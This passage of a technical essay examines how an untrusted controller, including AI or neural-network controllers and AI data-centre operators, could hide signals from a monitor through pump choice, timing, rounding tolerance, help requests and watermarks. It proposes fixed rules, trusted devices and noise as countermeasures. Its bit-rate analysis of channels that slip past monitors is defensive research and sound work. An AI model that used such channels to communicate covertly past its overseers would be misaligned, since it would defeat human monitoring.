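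The owner can repair this by fitting each pump with current and flow meters that the controller cannot write to, and publishing the readings that count as a failure. An idle pump gives no useful reading, so the rule also has to say when to test it. The owner then has to trust the meters. In Herzberg and Kfir's work, a corrupt sensor signalled through an honest controller, and a fixed rule would also pass on such a signal.

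An estimate of the plant's state can carry a hidden signal in the same way. The microscope's rule is u = −Kx, but if the controller supplies x, it can add 0.1 micrometres to the true position and so move the stage by the same amount. It could send this same signal before there was a rule, when it was allowed a 1% loss. To prevent this, the monitor can compute the estimate himself from the raw readings, using a published Kalman filter with a published starting value. But he can use only readings that he trusts, and the controller may have a better sensor that he cannot verify, in which case giving up that sensor would make the control worse.

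Prices and other cost weights need the same protection. With the small convex term in the cost, two power stations with equal fuel prices split a 100-megawatt load 50/50. A price difference of only 0.4 cents per megawatt-hour moves the split to 51/49, and a difference of 12 cents moves it to 80/20. A controller that could misstate a $40 fuel price by 0.3% in either direction could therefore again choose among all 61 splits and send 5.9 bits. To prevent this, the owner can take the prices from a dated table published by someone else. A larger convex term would make the split less sensitive to false prices, but would also move it further from the cheapest one when the prices really differ.

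### Timing

Suppose the rule starts a pump at ten o'clock and the monitor's log records only hours and minutes. A receiver who can hear the pump start could tell which of the 60 seconds in that minute it started, so each start could carry 5.9 bits.

Fixed time slots remove this choice. A small trusted device holds each command and releases it at the next tick of its own clock, so a receiver sees only the device's timing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose such a device for the network traffic of an AI data centre. They note that delaying the packets is not enough, because a sender could still choose how many to put in each window. If the device released traffic every 10 milliseconds, the sender could choose any number up to about 625,000, and that choice would carry about 19 bits per window. The order of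 packets from different connections could carry far more. They therefore also fix the number of packets for each connection and the order of the connections. In a waterworks, three pumps that start in the same slot also need a fixed order, or the order can carry 2.6 bits.

Holding a command also delays it. If every command to the microscope's motor arrived one full step late, each error would contain the drift of two steps instead of one, and the control cost would double. The slots must therefore be much shorter than the control step, but long enough for the controller to finish its calculation every time. A controller can also send a signal by deliberately missing a slot, so the device needs a fixed fallback, such as repeating the last command, and the monitor has to count the misses.

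### Requests for help

A controller usually needs some way to request maintenance or hand over to a person. If it can request a technician once a week, at any hour, its choice of hour (or of making no request) can carry 7.4 bits a week. A free-text explanation could carry much more.

Hardware failures raise the same problem in a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 processors would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. An operator who faked failures at that rate could choose which of about 8,000 points to interrupt each response at, sending about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,000 bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues suggest watching for unusual failure rates and, if the leak is still too large, having the trusted device add false failures that look the same from outside.

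A plant owner can publish the readings that trigger a request and require a person to approve and log any other request as an override. The approver can replace the controller's explanation with one from a short list and send routine requests at a fixed time each week. The controller's choice of whether to ask can then carry at most one bit a week. Approval does not remove that bit, because a person can confirm that a pump needs service without knowing whether the controller would have asked if it had no signal to send.

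Emergency stops can't wait for a weekly slot or for approval, so the owner has to accept that a controller with an emergency stop can occasionally use it to send a bit. The owner can discourage this by investigating every stop.

### Two computers, two answers

If a neural network computes the rule, rounding differences complicate checks on it, as they do for language models. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces these differences to the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits computes (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000 but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. In the first case, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition, while in the second it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

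Graphics processors repeat the same calculation reliably, as the article shows with a matrix multiplication that gave an identical result 1,000 times in a row. But results can change when the load on the server changes. Programs that calculate in a fixed order whatever the load prevent this, although results can still change with the hardware or the software version. These small differences can themselves reveal information. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), someone who compares repeated outputs may be able to infer a server's hardware, batch size or load.

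*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends integer arithmetic as the simplest way to make a network's calculations repeatable. Integer sums are exact, so the order of addition does not matter unless a total becomes too large for the computer to store.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested this on Raspberry Pi computers, which are closer to plant controllers than data-centre servers are. They ran a small image classifier in ordinary floating-point arithmetic with two software back ends on the same machine. The outputs differed for all 1,000 images and matched in only 15 of 23 binary digits on average, but the predicted label never changed. An 8-bit integer version gave identical outputs with both back ends and on all four computers. A classifier's user may never notice such differences, but if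 a controller's output is a valve opening, every digit is part of the action.

Using integers for the sums does not guarantee identical outputs, because most networks then scale and round the result. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) compared two standard programs for the same integer calculation and found that they agreed exactly in only 8 of a language model's 196 layers. When the scaling factors were all powers of two, they agreed in all 196. Models of three sizes then produced identical text with both programs for all eight test prompts, up from none. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

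Chen also tested whether a monitor could tolerate small differences. Chen deliberately introduced five kinds of rounding fault into the calculation, and checks with a tolerance missed four of them every time. Each fault moved a number by at most one step of its format, which is as far as legitimate rounding can move it. A monitor who accepts the correct value of a command and its two neighbours therefore lets the controller hide up to 1.6 bits in each number.

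Exact agreement also depends on the hardware. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra identify an instruction on some Intel-type processors that cuts off large intermediate totals, which can make integer results differ. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on video compression, notes that makers of neural-network chips have no common specification for exact results. On such chips, integer models can diverge more than floating-point ones because errors of one unit build up.

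The integer version is also a slightly different rule from the floating-point original. In *Towards Practical Real-Time Neural Video Compression* (2025), a 16-bit integer version of a video codec gave consistent results across devices but compressed about 3% less efficiently. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that is no faster than optimised floating-point software. Its results are identical across a group of machines but match those of the original floating-point model only within a tolerance. The owner should therefore publish the integer version as the rule and judge the plant's performance with it. If the floating-point network remained the official rule, the monitor would need a tolerance again.

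### The choice of rule

Somebody has to choose the rule, and the choice can carry a message. If there are N candidates, it can carry log₂ N bits.

The twelve pumps can be numbered in 12! ways, about 479 million. If the controller's supplier chooses the numbering, the order can carry 28.8 bits. A receiver learns the whole order only if demand varies enough to show which pump comes next at every level. If demand is always five pumps, he learns only which five come first, or 9.6 bits. Either way the leak happens once, whereas a free choice every hour allowed 231 bits a day. The supplier can leak again each time the rule is revised, so renumbering the pumps every week could send up to 28.8 bits a week.

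The owner can remove this choice by numbering the pumps himself, for example by their position in the hall, or by drawing lots after the supplier has delivered the software. This is easy for a list of pumps but much harder for a trained network.

Suppose a controller is a network with a million 8-bit weights, which nobody changes after installation. Its weights form a rule R, and in principle they could hold a message of up to 8 million bits that the trainer knew beforehand. If the network's actions depend only on the record and R, everything a receiver can observe follows from R and the disturbances. For a message M that is independent of the disturbances,

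I(M; Y₁, U₁, …, Yₙ, Uₙ) ≤ log₂ N

however long the plant runs. The limit is generous, but the pumps would take about 95 years to reveal 8 million bits at 231 bits a day. A 256-bit key would take little more than a day.

Such a network cannot report anything it learns later, unless the record contains it too. Let L be an event after installation, such as a conversation in the control room. The weights were fixed before it happened, so they contain nothing about it. Once Y and R are given, the action is determined, and

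I(L;U|Y,R) = 0.

The network would need a microphone, a changeable memory or some other input from outside the record to report the conversation. If the network keeps learning, a published training procedure must determine its new weights from the record, and the monitor has to repeat that procedure exactly.

A fixed rule can still pass the contents of the record to someone who does not have it. Suppose the office's record includes readings from a front-door sensor, and the supplier trains the network to run the left heater when the building is empty and the right one when somebody is inside. The network follows its rule, so the monitor finds no violation, but a burglar who can see the heaters can tell when the building is empty. I(M;U|Y) is zero because the monitor already knows whether anybody is inside.

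Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method for checking language models. The method detects a server that departs from the model, but not a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its own weights.

The owner can fix this by giving the network only the inputs its job requires and choosing a simple rule to break ties. The heating network would then set only the number of heaters to run, and the rule would pick which ones based on the clock. But some necessary inputs are confidential. For example, a factory's ventilation may have to follow its production rate, which lets anyone who hears the fans estimate the factory's output.

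### What engineers use the freedom for

Engineers have reasons to vary a plant's actions, and a badly chosen rule prevents useful variation. If pumps 1 to 5 always run, each works 8,760 hours a year while the other seven stand idle and may develop unnoticed faults. A public schedule that shifts the set of running pumps by one each day runs every pump for 3,650 hours a year and tests each one regularly. The date determines which pumps run, so the rotation adds no capacity for hidden signals. This schedule assumes that all the pumps wear equally. An owner who wants to favour the healthier ones can base the rule on running hours and vibration readings from independent meters.

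Under the least-norm rule, a controller with four reaction wheels can no longer use spare torque to keep the wheels away from top speed and standstill. Setting z from the logged wheel speeds restores this ability, but the monitor then has to check the speeds as well as the torques.

A fixed rule can make a plant harder to understand. Under u = −Kx, the microscope's next position is (A − BK)x plus the drift. With K = 1, the data look the same whether A and B are both 1 or both 1.2, because A − BK is zero either way. The owner would not notice if the motor became 20% stronger and uncorrected errors began to grow.

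Adding a test signal to the motor's commands solves this problem. A signal with a standard deviation of 0.1 micrometres would raise the control cost by 1%, and the owner could use it to estimate the motor's strength to within about 10% in 17 minutes, or to within 1% in 28 hours. If the signal comes from a public seed that the controller did not choose, the monitor can subtract it and check the rest of the command as before. A controller that learns by trial and error can also use such a seed to determine which actions it tries and when. The experiments still raise the control cost, and some plants cannot tolerate a random action at a bad moment.

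A public seed does not help when the plant has to be unpredictable to an adversary. If a security robot computes its patrol from a public seed, a burglar can compute it too. Cankaya and colleagues rejected a predictable rule for some network traffic fields because, although it would close the hidden channel, outsiders who could guess the next number could hijack a connection. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) discusses moving-target defence, in which a control system keeps changing its behaviour so that an intruder's knowledge of it goes out of date. The changes would have to be predictable to the monitor but nobody else.

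### Physical watermarking

Secret variation is also useful against an intruder who falsifies sensor data. In a replay attack, he records the readings of a healthy plant and plays them back while he damages it. A deterministic controller makes this easier because it responds to the old readings by repeating the old commands, so the readings and commands remain consistent with each other.

*Physical watermarking* adds a small secret random signal to the commands. Real readings contain the plant's response to the current signal, while a recording contains its response to an old one. For the microscope, the defender can multiply each watermark value by the next position reading and add up the products. The total grows steadily if the readings are real and stays near zero if they are a recording. With a watermark of 0.1 micrometres, the two totals are four standard errors apart after 1,600 steps,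 or 160 seconds. An alarm threshold midway between them would give the wrong result about 2% of the time in either case.

The watermark raises the LQG cost by the same 1% as any other noise of its size, and designers have to weigh this against faster detection. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes earlier work that also measured the loss as extra LQG cost. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) balance the two when the defender does not yet know the plant's parameters, by estimating them while the plant runs and adjusting the watermark as the estimates improve. They proved that the method converges to the best design and tested it on a numerical and an industrial example.

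Much of the evidence comes from simulations and laboratory equipment, but some comes from more realistic tests. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Power Magazine article, P.R. Kumar of Texas A&M University describes a simulated attack on the system that keeps a power grid's frequency steady. The attack began at minute 10, and the watermark exposed it at minute 11, whereas an operator would normally have noticed it at minute 18. Kumar also mentions proving-ground tests on a self-driving Lincoln car. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (2022) reports experiments on a real water-distribution testbed. A watermark can also be a random delay, like those other researchers added to valves. Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues (2021) added such delays to the control logic of industrial controllers and checked the controllers' timing for them in experiments on a water-treatment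 testbed. Fixed time slots would erase this watermark unless the trusted device that releases the commands added the delays itself.

Other researchers have tried to reduce or eliminate the added signal. *DynaMark* (2025) uses machine learning to adjust a watermark's strength as conditions change. On a digital model of a machine-tool controller, it used 70% less watermark energy than a watermark of constant strength, and tests on a real stepper motor supported the result. *Irradiance-Driven Natural Watermarking for Detection of False Data Injection in PV Inverters* (Bjorndal, Balahewa and colleagues, 2026) adds no signal. Changing sunlight makes the voltage inside a solar inverter fluctuate, and the method checks whether the reported output follows those fluctuations. In hardware tests it detected replayed data within 15 milliseconds. It exposed the most sophisticated attacks only when the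 internal voltage varied by 5% to 10%, and it relies on an uncompromised sensor for that voltage.

Sunlight works well with a fixed rule because the controller cannot choose it. An artificial watermark is more dangerous because an untrusted controller that generates it can replace the random numbers with an encrypted message of the same strength. The microscope would then leak 0.0072 bits per step to a receiver who sees the stage, and the owner would have permitted every movement. A controller that sets the watermark's strength, as *DynaMark* does, could also signal through that setting unless the monitor could recompute it.

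### Randomness the controller cannot choose

The solution is to have a separate trusted device add the random signal after the controller has given its command. The command that reaches the motor is then

U = g(Y) + s,

where s is the device's signal. The device gives the monitor a copy of s, and he checks that the rest equals g(Y). If s is independent of M, the proof for the fixed rule still holds, with s as one more disturbance.

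The controller must not select s. If it could reject a value and ask for another up to three times, it could choose among four values and send up to 2 bits. It should not see s in advance either, because it could give the values to an intruder who is falsifying the sensors, or time a request for help to coincide with a particular value. For a patrol or a watermark, the device can publish a cryptographic commitment to its seed each morning and reveal the seed the next day. The commitment hides the seed until then and prevents the device from changing it.

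An owner and a supplier who distrust each other may not agree on a device. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a coin-flip protocol for this case. Each side commits to a string of random bits, both reveal their strings, and the result has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. If one side commits to 0110 and the other to 1010, the result is 1100. As long as one side chooses at random, the other can't steer the result. The trusted device uses the results strictly in order, and both sides can check this. A side could still reject a result it disliked by refusing to reveal its string after seeing the other's, so a refusal has to count as a violation. The data-centre design is still a proposal, and its authors say it needs testing.

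### Why noise is not enough

If trusted noise is available, an owner might prefer to let the controller choose freely and add noise to obscure its signal. This weakens the channel but usually leaves some capacity. In the LQG model of Chen and Gündüz, capacity would be zero if the ratio of the control costs with and without the signal were 1. Added noise moves the ratio closer to 1, but the ratio never reaches it.

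For the microscope, trusted noise with nine times the variance of the drift would raise the control cost from 1 to 10. A hidden signal of 0.1 micrometres would still carry 620 bits a day, a tenth of the original rate. Noise reduces the capacity to zero only if it makes the outcome independent of the controller's command, as the random switch between two tied heaters does.

A fixed rule reduces the capacity for hidden signals to zero without adding noise, but it fails more abruptly than noise does. If the controller can falsify the list of working pumps, it regains all 9.6 bits at once, whereas noise still weakens a signal from a source nobody anticipated. An owner who is unsure of the sensors or clocks can therefore use both, with a rule for the known choices and a little trusted noise for timing and other details the rule may have missed.
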